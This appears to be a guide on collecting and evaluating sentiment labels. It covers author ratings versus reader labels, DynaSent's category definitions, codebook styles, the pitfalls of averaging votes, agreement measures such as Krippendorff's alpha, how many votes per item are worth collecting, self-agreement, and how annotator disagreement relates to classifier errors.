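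Readers may be worse at guessing authors' scores than these figures suggest, because Borgholt and colleagues kept only workers who came within two points of the author's score on at least 70 percent of the test questions. The rule also encouraged cautious answers. Borgholt and colleagues point out that a worker who expects a score between 6 and 10, most likely 10, does best to answer 8, which is within two points of every possibility. The crowdworkers used the ends of the scale less than the authors had.

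They also trained a simple word-counting model on each kind of rating. Its average error was 1.66 points when trained and tested on the authors' scores, and 1.31 on the crowdworkers' scores. Part of this gap arises because the crowdworkers' ratings cluster nearer the middle, which makes them easier to predict. On reviews selected so that both sets of ratings had the same spread, the errors were 1.52 and 1.34. The model predicted the authors' scores slightly better after training on the crowdworkers' ratings (1.60) than on the authors' own (1.66). The difference is small and the model is primitive by current standards, but the result suggests that developers who want to predict ratings should at least try training on reader labels.

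The rating is the right target when the goal is to measure the author's satisfaction. Vidigal was right to score models against customers' own ratings because the aim was to identify unhappy customers from their support requests, even though some requests contained no hint of dissatisfaction. Reader labels are better for finding out what reviews convey or testing how well a model reads.

### Which categories to offer

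A developer who gets labels from readers also has to decide which categories to offer them. Mohammad (2016), in *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation*, notes that most projects simply ask whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. This works for simple expressions of sentiment, but for many other sentences annotators are unsure what to choose and label inconsistently.

Potts and colleagues built DynaSent partly to fix the neutral category. Their first classifier, trained on existing datasets, scored poorly on neutral reviews from Amazon (an F1 of 53.7), as well as on those from Yelp and the treebank. They attributed this to the labels, since people use three stars and the middle of a slider to mean several things.

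They therefore gave their annotators four options, each with a one-line definition:

- **Positive:** the sentence "conveys information about the author's positive evaluative sentiment".
- **Negative:** the same wording, with "negative" in place of "positive".
- **No sentiment:** the sentence reveals nothing about whether the author's view is positive or negative.
- **Mixed sentiment:** the sentence contains both kinds of feeling, "with no clear overall sentiment".

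Annotators never saw the word "neutral", which Potts and colleagues use only as a short name for "no sentiment". The wording matters because an annotator who is unsure, or who finds a meal average, can easily choose "neutral" but has to think harder before saying that a sentence conveys no sentiment.

Potts and colleagues collected sentences in two rounds. The first round used sentences from Yelp reviews, half of which a classifier had called positive in one-star reviews or negative in five-star reviews. In the second, crowdworkers wrote or edited sentences to fool an improved classifier. In both rounds, five other people labeled each sentence. Potts and colleagues removed workers who disagreed with the other annotators more than 80 percent of the time and collected new votes to replace theirs.

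| Majority label in the training set | Round 1: Yelp sentences | Round 2: written to fool a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 21,391 (22.6%) | 6,038 (32.6%) |
| Negative | 14,021 (14.8%) | 4,579 (24.7%) |
| No sentiment | 45,076 (47.7%) | 2,448 (13.2%) |
| Mixed | 3,900 (4.1%) | 3,334 (18.0%) |
| No majority | 10,071 (10.7%) | 2,136 (11.5%) |

The second round has a high share of mixed sentences partly because the classifier could not answer "mixed", so workers often fooled it by writing a sentence with both praise and criticism. The share of sentences without a majority label was about the same in both rounds, so a separate mixed option does not eliminate split votes.

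When their workers relabeled 1,101 treebank sentences with these options, 83 percent of the positive sentences and 84 percent of the negative ones kept their label, and only seven switched between positive and negative. Of the neutral sentences, only 19 percent kept their label. The choice of categories therefore hardly affects the labels of clearly positive or negative reviews, but it largely determines which reviews count as neutral.

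Potts and colleagues then trained a second classifier, adding DynaSent's first round to the training data. On that round's test sentences it scored 83.5 for neutral, 80.4 for positive and 80.2 for negative, so neutral text is not always the hardest to classify. Its neutral scores on the treebank, Yelp and Amazon were still between 45 and 57. The comparison favors DynaSent, though, because its test sets contain only sentences on which at least four of the five annotators agreed.

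As the first classifier trained on more DynaSent sentences, its neutral score rose on DynaSent but fell sharply on the older datasets, because it could not fit two definitions of neutral at once. A developer who merges datasets should therefore check that neutral is defined the same way in each, or the datasets' neutral examples will conflict.

Potts and colleagues trained the second classifier on all five votes instead of the majority label. This let them use the sentences that had no majority, and it consistently produced slightly better classifiers. The classifier still had only three possible answers, and mixed was not one of them, so they turned each mixed vote into two training examples, one positive and one negative. A sentence with three mixed votes and two negative ones, for example, appears in the training data as both positive and negative.

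DynaSent's development and test sets leave out sentences that most annotators labeled mixed. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) notes that a model trained on all four labels is therefore tested on a different mix of classes. A high score on DynaSent shows that a classifier can separate factual sentences from opinions, but not that it can recognize mixed reviews.

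In *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, Beno (2025) tested newer models on DynaSent. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes. To estimate human performance, Potts and colleagues shuffled the five votes for each sentence to form five artificial annotators and scored each against the gold labels.

| | DynaSent round 1 | DynaSent round 2 | Treebank, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
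| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 81.0 | 80.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o after further training | 90.6 | 89.0 | 74.0 |
| Human estimate | 88.0 | 90.0 | not available |

Potts and colleagues said they would count a round as solved once a model scored about as well as the human estimate. GPT-4o met that standard on both rounds, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. A model can beat the human estimate because the artificial annotators behind that estimate include every dissenting vote, while a model only has to match the majority.

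The further training raised GPT-4o's score by about nine points on DynaSent and two on the treebank. About 92 percent of the training sentences came from DynaSent, so GPT-4o had much more chance to learn DynaSent's definition of neutral than the treebank's. Beno's instructions to the model without further training told it not to answer "mixed", which suggests it might otherwise have done so.

Even with four options, annotators have no good label for a review that depends on missing context. If they can't tell whether a remark is sarcastic, they have to guess or misuse another label. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) offered both "Mixed" and "Indeterminate" to the three native speakers who labeled their 3,565 Setswana tweets. An extra option helps only if annotators know when to use it, and annotators of an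 earlier set of English tweets seldom chose a catch-all option called "Complicated".

### One rule for everyone, or each reader's own reading

Annotators with the same options can still apply them differently. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of codebook. A prescriptive codebook sets one rule, which annotators apply whether or not they share the view behind it. With a descriptive codebook, annotators report their own reading. For the diner whose waitress "helped me pick from the traditional menu", a prescriptive codebook might count implied gratitude as positive, while with a descriptive one each annotator would label the sentence as it comes across to them.

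Under a prescriptive codebook, a split vote shows that something needs fixing. An annotator may have misapplied the rules, through carelessness or because the text is difficult. Or the rules may not cover the text, which makes it ambiguous until the developer adds a rule that does. Under a descriptive codebook, a split vote may show that people read the review differently, which may be exactly what the developer wanted to learn. It may also come from a careless annotator, which is hard to detect when no answer is officially correct. Röttger and colleagues therefore warn that low agreement under a descriptive codebook shows how subjective the task is, not how good the labels are.

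Descriptive labels also need many more annotators. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a developer needs dozens or even hundreds of people from a population to find out how that population reads each text. Five votes can show that a review divides readers, but not in what proportion.

Many datasets follow neither approach consistently. Socher and colleagues gave the treebank's annotators a descriptive instruction, telling them that there was no right answer, but then merged their ratings into one gold label, which makes sense only if there is a right answer.

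Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by having 60 people, in three groups of 20, label 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, and on average two members agreed on 74 percent of posts. Another group received detailed guidelines, and agreement rose to 94 percent. The last group received only a one-line definition of hate speech. Their agreement was 73 percent, about the same as with no definition, so the definition did not lead people to apply a common rule. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement like Cohen's kappa but works for larger groups, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 for the three groups.

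For sentiment, a larger experiment found the opposite. In *Disambiguating sentiment annotation* (Äyräväinen, Hinds and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers wrote 252 sentences of nine types, most of them known to be hard to label, such as sarcasm, rhetorical questions and reports of two people's conflicting opinions. Then 106 native English speakers labeled every sentence positive, negative, neutral or mixed. Half of them had a few lines of instructions with two examples, and the other half had a definition of sentiment, three examples for each label and guidance on each type of sentence. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.59 with the short instructions and 0.50 with the detailed ones.

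A week later, everyone labeled 72 of the sentences again, following the same instructions. People with short instructions repeated their earlier label 80 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for those with detailed instructions, a difference that could be due to chance.

The groups differed most on sentences like "I liked the food, but the waiter was rude." Annotators with the detailed instructions had to decide whether one feeling was stronger and answer "mixed" only if the two were equal. Some found this hard, and one asked, "does bored trump like?" Most annotators with the short instructions used a simpler rule and counted any sentence with both praise and blame as mixed. Their instructions had included that sentence as the example of a mixed one, so the short version was arguably clearer for this type of sentence.

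The short instructions produced higher agreement, but the detailed ones more often produced the labels the researchers wanted. Each sentence had an intended label, which its writer and at least two independent checkers had accepted. The majority label matched it for 86 percent of sentences in the group with detailed instructions and 79 percent in the group with short ones. On sentences such as "England lost to France", where the answer depends on whose side the reader takes, the figures were 93 and 75 percent. The comparison favors the group with detailed instructions, because the intended labels follow the rules that group had read. But a prescriptive codebook is meant to get annotators to follow such rules, and a developer who judged the two versions by agreement alone would have picked the one that produced fewer of the intended labels.

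The two experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why their results conflict. Röttger and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about tweets from an existing collection, whereas Äyräväinen and colleagues asked for one of four labels on sentences they had chosen for being awkward. Comments from the second experiment suggest why rules fail. Annotators complained about the length of the instructions, and some fell back on intuition or ignored rules they disagreed with. Contrary to the instructions, one labeled sports results neutral because they are facts.

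A codebook therefore needs rules that annotators can apply quickly, and its writer should test them on a small batch before paying for the whole set. The most important rules settle choices that annotators would otherwise make for themselves, such as whose sentiment counts. Äyräväinen and colleagues gave the speaker's opinion and other people's opinions equal weight, and they note that Mohammad's guidelines do not. DynaSent's definitions mention only the author. "My girlfriend loved it" is positive under the rules of Äyräväinen and colleagues, but an annotator following DynaSent could reasonably answer "no sentiment".

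### How averaging creates neutral labels

Some projects ask for a rating on a scale instead of a category, and then average the ratings. This can produce a neutral label for a review that almost nobody considers neutral. Suppose five annotators rate a review from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive). Two choose −2, two choose +2 and one chooses 0:

(−2 − 2 + 2 + 2 + 0) / 5 = 0

The average is exactly neutral, the same as for a review that all five rated 0.

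| Votes | Average | Nearest label to the average | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five neutral | 0 | Neutral | Neutral |
| Two strongly negative, one neutral, two strongly positive | 0 | Neutral | None |
| Three strongly negative, two strongly positive | −0.4 | Neutral | Strongly negative |

In the last row, the average rounds to neutral even though nobody voted neutral. A classifier trained on such labels learns to treat strong disagreement as a lack of sentiment. Taking the median instead doesn't solve the problem, because the median in the second row is also 0.

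Averaging works well when there is one right answer and the annotators' mistakes fall on both sides of it. In the IMDb study, individual crowdworkers were 1.15 points from the author's score on average, but the mean of five was 0.96 points away. Averaging fails when annotators hold two different views, because the midpoint may be a view that nobody holds. Before averaging, a developer can check the spread of the ratings. The standard deviation is 0 for the first review in the table and about 1.8 for the second. As a simple safeguard, the developer can keep the individual votes for every review and assign a neutral label only if most annotators chose neutral.

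### Matching labels to the purpose

| Purpose | Source of labels | Categories | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how satisfied customers are | Author's rating | The site's own scale, including the middle | None for readers, but record how the site explains its scale to authors |
| Sort reviews by a fixed policy, such as sending complaints to staff | Readers | Positive, negative, no sentiment, mixed, cannot tell | Prescriptive, with a rule for each common dispute |
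| Learn how an audience reads reviews | Many readers from that audience | The same five | Descriptive, keeping every vote |
| Train cheaply on a large collection, then test how well the model reads | Ratings for training, readers for the test set | The same for both, as far as possible | Prescriptive for the test set |

In the last case, the three-star reviews are the weakest part of the training data. A developer can have readers relabel some of them, or leave them out and take neutral examples from a dataset with reader labels. Labeling the same test reviews both ways, as Hossain and colleagues did, is worthwhile for a system that has to serve two purposes. If a model scores well against one set of labels and badly against the other, the developer can see whether the model classifies the text wrongly or the authors' ratings reflect something missing from the text.

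## Collecting several judgments per review and measuring disagreement

A developer who keeps every vote has to decide how to measure disagreement among the votes and how many to collect.

### Disagreement on one review

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of annotators who chose the same label for a review. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives this formula:

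Σ n_c (n_c − 1) / (n (n − 1))

Here n is the number of annotators, n_c is the number who chose label c, and the sum runs over the labels. If four of five annotators chose positive and one chose neutral, the result is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 12/20 = 0.6.

Entropy measures how evenly the votes are spread. It is calculated as −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, where p_c is the share of votes for label c. For the same review, this is −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2), or about 0.72 bits. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 bit when two labels each get half the votes. With more than two labels, it can exceed 1 bit.

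| Five votes | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4-1 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 3-2 | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| 3-1-1 | 0.3 | 1.37 |
| 2-2-1 | 0.2 | 1.52 |

Both measures treat every pair of labels as equally different. A review with three positive and two neutral votes gets the same score as one with three positive and two negative votes, though the second disagreement is more serious.

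### Agreement across a whole dataset

Krippendorff's alpha summarizes agreement over a whole dataset:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement. If every review has the same number of votes, it equals 1 minus the average pairwise agreement. D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, which is how often two votes drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ. Alpha also works when some votes are missing, so annotators don't all have to label the same reviews.

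Suppose five people label each of 100 reviews positive or negative. They split 5-0 on 60 reviews, 4-1 on 20 and 3-2 on 20. The average pairwise agreement is 0.80, so the observed disagreement D_o is 0.20. If half of all the votes are negative, the expected disagreement D_e is about 0.50 and alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.60. Now suppose the splits are the same but the majority is positive on every review. Only 60 of the 500 votes are negative, D_e falls to about 0.21, and alpha drops to 0.05.

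The annotators agree equally often in both cases, but in the second, two random votes would match almost as often. The low alpha is partly justified, because the votes give little evidence that these annotators can recognize a negative review, but it is a much weaker measure of how well they handle positive ones. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes an extreme case with 100 posts, one of them hateful. One annotator finds it and the other labels everything harmless. They agree on 99 percent of posts, but Cohen's kappa and alpha are both 0. Neutral reviews are often rare, so a developer should report raw agreement and the number of votes for each label alongside alpha.

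Alpha also doesn't identify which reviews are ambiguous. If the votes had instead split 5-0 on 50 of the 100 reviews and 4-1 on the other 50, average pairwise agreement would still be 0.80 and alpha, with balanced votes, still 0.60. But none of the reviews would be closely divided, compared with 20 in the first dataset.

Alpha also doesn't show whether one person caused the disagreement, but comparing annotators in pairs does. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026), three people marked eight emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Alpha was between 0.09 and 0.28, depending on the emotion. One annotator had marked emotions in only 184 sentences, which Ohman and Koufakou attribute to a lack of engagement. That annotator's overlap with the other two, measured by F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.08 when blanks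 counted as "no emotion" and 0.38 to 0.40 on the 184 sentences alone.

A high alpha is not proof of good labels either. As James points out, annotators can agree because the guidelines are oversimplified or biased.

### How little five votes reveal

We can't observe how every possible reader would label a review, but we can assume it and calculate what five votes would show. Suppose that:

- there are only two labels;
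- 80 percent of reviews are clear, meaning that 95 of 100 readers would choose the same label;
- 20 percent are divided, meaning that readers split 70 to 30;
- the five annotators are a random sample of readers and vote independently.

The binomial formula gives the chance that exactly k of five annotators choose the more popular label, where p is the share of all readers who would choose it:

C(5, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(5 − k)

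C(5, k) is the number of ways to pick k annotators out of five. For a clear review, the chance that all five choose the popular label is 0.95⁵ = 0.774, and the chance that all five choose the other label is negligible, so about 23 percent of clear reviews get at least one dissenting vote. About 17 percent of divided reviews get a unanimous vote, since 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ = 0.168 + 0.002.

A 4-1 vote can also go either way. Its chance is 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.204 for a clear review, plus a negligible amount for the reverse, and 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.389 for a divided one. Multiplying by 800 clear and 200 divided reviews gives the expected counts in a set of 1,000:

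| Vote | Clear reviews | Divided reviews | Share that are divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 619 | 34 | 5% |
| 4-1 | 163 | 78 | 32% |
| 3-2 | 18 | 88 | 83% |

A single dissent is weak evidence of a real division. Clear reviews are so common that most reviews with a 4-1 vote are clear ones that one person labeled by mistake or read unusually. A 3-2 vote is much stronger evidence.

These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. The next table shows the share of divided reviews when we change one assumption at a time.

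| Assumption | 5-0 | 4-1 | 3-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5% | 32% | 83% |
| Only 5% of reviews are divided | 1% | 9% | 51% |
| Only 90 of 100 readers agree on clear reviews | 7% | 23% | 58% |

The last row is realistic for paid annotators. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, checked workers on items that more than 95 percent of 50 earlier workers had labeled the same way. Even after a qualifying test and training, they averaged about 92 percent accuracy on these easy items.

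The assumption that votes are independent is also optimistic. One careless annotator may label hundreds of reviews, so the same person may cast the dissenting vote in many of a batch's 4-1 splits. Adding a third or fourth sentiment category gives annotators more ways to disagree.

Having few votes can also bias some measures of disagreement. For a review that divides readers 70 to 30, the entropy over all readers is 0.88 bits, but the entropy of five votes averages 0.71 bits. Pairwise agreement doesn't have this bias. It is 0.58 over all readers, and the mean for five votes is the same, although no single review with two labels and five votes can score exactly 0.58.

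### What a hundred votes showed

No sentiment dataset described so far has enough votes per text to test this calculation, but Nie and colleagues collected enough votes for textual inference. In this task, annotators read a context and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For their dataset, ChaosNLI, they collected 100 new votes on each of 3,113 items from two established datasets, SNLI and MNLI. Only three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label for each of these items.

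The new majority label differed from the old one for 25 percent of the SNLI items and 32 percent of the MNLI items. In the two-label calculation above, when five votes split 3-2, the majority label is the less popular one among all readers about 26 percent of the time. The match is partly luck, since we chose the shares of clear and divided reviews ourselves and textual inference has three labels, but it suggests that the calculation isn't wildly off.

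Two items with the same original votes, three for entailment and two for neutral, got very different votes from the 100 new annotators. The first context describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Of the new annotators, 93 chose neutral. The second context describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The new votes on this item divided 50 to 50.

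Even 100 votes per item don't always produce a stable majority label. Nie and colleagues had a separate group of workers label 200 SNLI items and 200 MNLI items another 100 times each. The two groups' majority labels matched on 94 percent of the SNLI items and 86 percent of the MNLI items.

Unanimous votes can also hide disagreement. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 votes on each of 100 SNLI items that had started out 5-0. The average entropy of these items was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for SNLI items that had only a three-vote majority, so the 5-0 items drew much less disagreement on average, but some still drew it. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) used 12 unanimous items to catch inattentive annotators, but new annotators disagreed on those as well and gave sensible reasons.

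In an example from *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), the context mentions wax models on display in a museum, and the statement is that thousands of people come to see them. All five original annotators answered neutral. When at least ten new people labeled it, neutral received 73 percent and entailment 23 percent, because some reasoned that museums usually draw crowds. Part of that shift may come from the wording of the question, "most likely to be true," and from letting annotators choose more than one label.

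### When to buy more votes

A developer with a limited budget should collect extra votes for split reviews first. In the set of 1,000, adding five votes to each of the 347 split reviews takes about 1,730 votes and covers 166 of the 200 divided reviews, which is about 10 votes per divided review. Adding five votes to each unanimous review takes about 3,270 votes and covers the other 34, which is about 96 votes per divided review.

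If the aim is a reliable majority label, the 3-2 reviews should come first. Their five-vote majority is the less popular label about a quarter of the time, compared with about 2 percent of the time for 4-1 reviews. If the aim is to find the reviews that divide readers, the 4-1 group needs votes as well. The calculation gives these results for a 4-1 review after five more votes:

| Total dissents from the first majority, out of ten votes | Chance that the review is divided |
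|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 or more | 91% |

A developer can stop after the first or last result, but a review with two dissents needs still more votes.

Because we picked these reviews for having a dissent among their first five votes, the combined ten votes overstate the disagreement. Clear reviews that started at 4-1 would average 12.5 percent dissent over ten votes, although only 5 percent of readers dissent on them. To estimate how readers divide on a review, a developer should use only the new votes. Adding votes to a small random sample of unanimous reviews would also help estimate how many of them divide readers.

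Estimating the actual proportions takes many more votes, as Röttger and colleagues warned. If readers split 70 to 30, the margin of error on the larger share, calculated as 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), is about 20 percentage points with 20 votes and 9 points with 100.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) drew smaller samples from ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item to measure how quickly the estimates improve as votes are added. The correlation between an item's entropy in the sample and its entropy in all 100 votes was 0.44 for 3 votes, 0.74 for 10 and 0.85 for 20. Nearly all of these items started with a split vote. The correlations would probably be higher in an ordinary collection with many clear items, because clear items are easy to tell from divided ones.

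Kohli also trained a language model on the vote shares from samples of different sizes. The model can do well by predicting vote shares close to the human ones or by ranking items by how much people disagree. Training on 100 votes improved the model compared with training on the majority label alone, and the table shows how much of that improvement each sample size achieved.

| Votes per item | Matching the vote shares | Ranking items by disagreement |
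|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Matching the shares takes fewer votes than ranking because it depends mostly on the share of the most common label, which a small sample estimates fairly well. Ranking also depends on the smaller shares. Kohli expects the pattern, but not the exact numbers, to hold for other tasks. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) also puts the useful limit at about 20 annotators per item, because estimates of polarization (how far annotators fall into opposing groups) improve only slightly beyond that.

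The same money could instead pay for single votes on more reviews. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work by Dorner and Hardt showing that, under certain assumptions about comparisons with two outcomes, labeling more items can be the better choice when the budget is large. This is plausible for comparing two classifiers, but with only one vote per review, we can't tell which reviews readers disagree on.

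### Asking the same person twice

Collecting labels from more annotators shows how much people differ, but not whether each person would give the same answer again. Researchers measure this self-agreement, also called intra-annotator agreement, by having people label the same text twice without telling them it is a repeat.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes two reasons annotators may disagree. They may interpret a text differently, or they may express their own interpretations inconsistently. If every annotator had a settled reading, each would give a text the same label every time, however much they disagreed with one another.

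Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, tested this on four tasks, including labeling tweets as positive, negative or objective. For each task, they chose 50 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed strongly. Sixteen crowdworkers labeled all of them twice, two weeks apart. On the sentiment tweets, two different workers agreed 63.6 percent of the time, and a worker agreed with their own earlier label 69.2 percent of the time. Because workers contradicted themselves nearly as often as they contradicted each other, stable differences of opinion can account for only a small part of the disagreement. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary tweets, since these were chosen for being contentious.

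Abercrombie and colleagues proposed reading the two measures together:

| | Annotators disagree with each other | Annotators agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotators repeat their own labels** | Stable personal views | Straightforward text |
| **Annotators change their own labels** | Ambiguous or difficult text, or poor work | Rare: systematic errors or changed values |

Of the 50 sentiment tweets, 46 percent fell in the lower left cell and only 10 percent in the upper left. To check the scheme, two researchers read the items and called each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their judgments did not match the cells, and for sentiment they hardly agreed with each other (kappa 0.11). Self-agreement can therefore measure consistency, but it cannot by itself explain a particular dissent, because an annotator who has misunderstood the codebook will make the same mistake both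 times.

Annotators should not label the same review again too soon, because those who remember their first answer may copy it. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which annotators became less consistent with their own earlier labels as the interval grew.

### Tweets in thirteen languages

Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, measured self-agreement on a much larger scale. Their 83 annotators labeled more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages as negative, neutral or positive, based on the poster's attitude. This took an estimated 38 months of combined labor. The researchers had about 15 percent of the tweets labeled twice, either by the same annotator or by two different ones.

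They then used alpha to compare self-agreement, agreement between annotators and the performance of a classifier. Their version of alpha treats the labels as ordered, so confusing positive with negative counts four times as much as confusing either with neutral. Agreement measured this way was on average 18 percent higher than when the labels were treated as unrelated categories, which they take as evidence that annotators see neutral as between the other two. A project that also offers a "mixed" label must decide where mixed belongs on the scale before using this version.

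| Language | Annotators | Self-agreement | Between annotators | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 | 0.739 | 0.613 | 0.516 |
| Polish | 8 | 0.757 | 0.571 | 0.528 |
| Slovenian | 7 | 0.683 | 0.485 | 0.443 |
| Bulgarian | 18 | 0.719 | 0.367 | 0.375 |
| German | 5 | 0.666 | 0.344 | 0.425 |
| Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian | 13 | 0.763 | 0.329 | 0.465 |
| Albanian | 13 | 0.447 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
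| Spanish | 5 | 0.245 | 0.121 | 0.110 |
| Russian | 1 | 0.782 | none | 0.490 |
| Swedish | 1 | 0.676 | none | 0.517 |
| Hungarian | 1 | 0.667 | none | 0.469 |
| Slovak | 1 | 0.610 | none | 0.460 |
| Portuguese | 1 | 0.609 | none | 0.391 |

Mozetič and colleagues use self-agreement to identify poor annotators. One person labeled more than 95 percent of the Spanish tweets and had a self-agreement of 0.24, measured on about 40,000 repeats. The classifier trained on the Spanish data did little better than chance, and its performance fell as they added more tweets. They concluded that labeling more than 250,000 Spanish tweets was largely wasted effort. A check on the first few thousand would have exposed the problem.

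Mozetič and colleagues treat agreement between annotators as an estimate of how hard the task is and an approximate upper limit on a classifier's score. The Polish classifier stopped improving at about 150,000 tweets, close to the agreement between annotators, while the English one was still improving at about 90,000. However, classifiers scored higher than the annotators' agreement in Bulgarian, German, the combined Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian set and, barely, Albanian. They argue that agreement below 0.4 indicates problems with the annotation and is a poor guide to the task's difficulty.

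The German data support this. Two people labeled over 90 percent of the tweets, and their self-agreement was 0.59 and 0.76. Across the German data, annotators repeated their own label 81 percent of the time but matched another annotator only 50 percent of the time. This suggests that annotators were each fairly consistent but followed different rules, which a clearer codebook might have fixed. The gap was smaller for English, where the rates were 78 and 68 percent.

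A single agreement figure for the combined set can mislead, because the only tweets labeled by two different people were 1,880 Serbian ones. One person labeled all the Croatian and Bosnian tweets, with self-agreement of 0.78 and 0.72. A classifier trained only on the Croatian tweets reached 0.59, the highest for any language, but this shows only that it learned one consistent person's labels. Nobody checked whether other Croatian speakers would agree with those labels.

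As rules of thumb, Mozetič and colleagues suggest self-agreement above 0.6 and agreement between annotators above 0.4, based on these datasets and four others. They also recommend labeling 20 percent of texts twice, monitoring both kinds of agreement throughout, and having a senior annotator settle the most extreme disagreements and write a short guideline for each. Their classifiers are far behind current ones, but this advice doesn't depend on the classifier. For training, they labeled tweets with one positive and one negative vote as neutral, which is worth avoiding because it has the same drawback as averaging.

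### Asking annotators how sure they are

Asking annotators how confident they are takes less work than collecting a second vote, since it adds only one question. Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021), in *Emotion Ratings*, had three people decide whether each of 700 sentences was emotional or neutral and rate their confidence from 1 to 3. Fleiss's kappa was about 0 (chance level) for the lowest confidence rating, 0.03 for the middle one and 0.39 for the highest. When two annotators disagreed, the one who called the sentence emotional was usually not very sure.

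Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, found a weaker link between confidence and agreement in textual inference. Five people labeled each of 225 items and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 on items with a 5-0 vote, 4.94 on 4-1 items and 4.67 on 3-2 items. Annotators were still fairly sure about the divided items, so many of the disagreements were between people who both felt they were right. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), where annotators rated how subjective texts were, confidence had almost no relation to disagreement (a correlation of −0.09).

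Low confidence is therefore a useful warning, but high confidence doesn't show that other readers would agree. The warning may be most useful on unanimous reviews, where the votes show no disagreement. A developer could use some of the extra votes on the unanimous reviews with the lowest confidence and some on a random sample of unanimous reviews, then compare the results to see whether the ratings help find disagreement.

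## Testing whether disagreement predicts classifier errors

If annotators split on the same reviews that classifiers get wrong, a developer can use the votes to find hard reviews before running a classifier. The simplest test is to group the reviews in a test set by how much the annotators agreed and score a classifier on each group. Classifiers usually do worse where people agree less. The reason is harder to establish because the same votes usually determine both the groups and the gold labels.

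### Scores by agreement on 7,026 tweets

Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Sentiment Analysis*, ran this test on English tweets, most of them about sport, food, media or consumer technology. Five crowdworkers labeled each tweet objective (no sentiment), positive, negative or "complicated" (ambiguous or mixed sentiment). Workers had to pass a qualifying test, and the researchers kept only the labels of those who scored at least 80 percent on further test questions hidden among the tweets.

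They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the majority label, and scored it by macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They left out tweets that had no majority label or whose majority label was "complicated".

| Votes for the top label | Tweets | Share of all tweets | Objective majority | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 2,415 | 34.4% | 78% | 0.80 |
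| 4 of 5 | 2,090 | 29.7% | 63% | 0.68 |
| 3 of 5 | 1,968 | 28.0% | 50% | 0.53 |
| 2 of 5 | 553 | 7.9% | no majority | not scored |

Kenyon-Dean and colleagues concluded that disagreement is not simply human error. They argued that if it were, the groups would contain similar tweets and the classifier would score the same on each group.

Few workers used the "complicated" option. It was the majority choice for 62 tweets, or 0.9 percent. Only one tweet got all five votes for it, and it described a phone as "so big and hard to use but I still like it". The 13 tweets with at least four such votes were nearly all clearly mixed. On ambiguous tweets, workers split their votes among the other labels. For example, "i am really missing the food my family makes rn" got two positive votes, two negative and one objective. When the researchers tried including "complicated" tweets among the test questions,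 good annotators protested.

To test whether a classifier could learn to spot such tweets, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues merged the 62 with the 553 that had no majority. On this merged class, the classifier's F1 was 0.16. It found 14 percent of the tweets, and 20 percent of its "complicated" predictions were correct. Random guesses of "complicated" would be right about 9 percent of the time, so the classifier had learned something, but too little to be useful. The class was also an awkward target because it combined openly mixed tweets with any tweet on which workers had scattered their votes.

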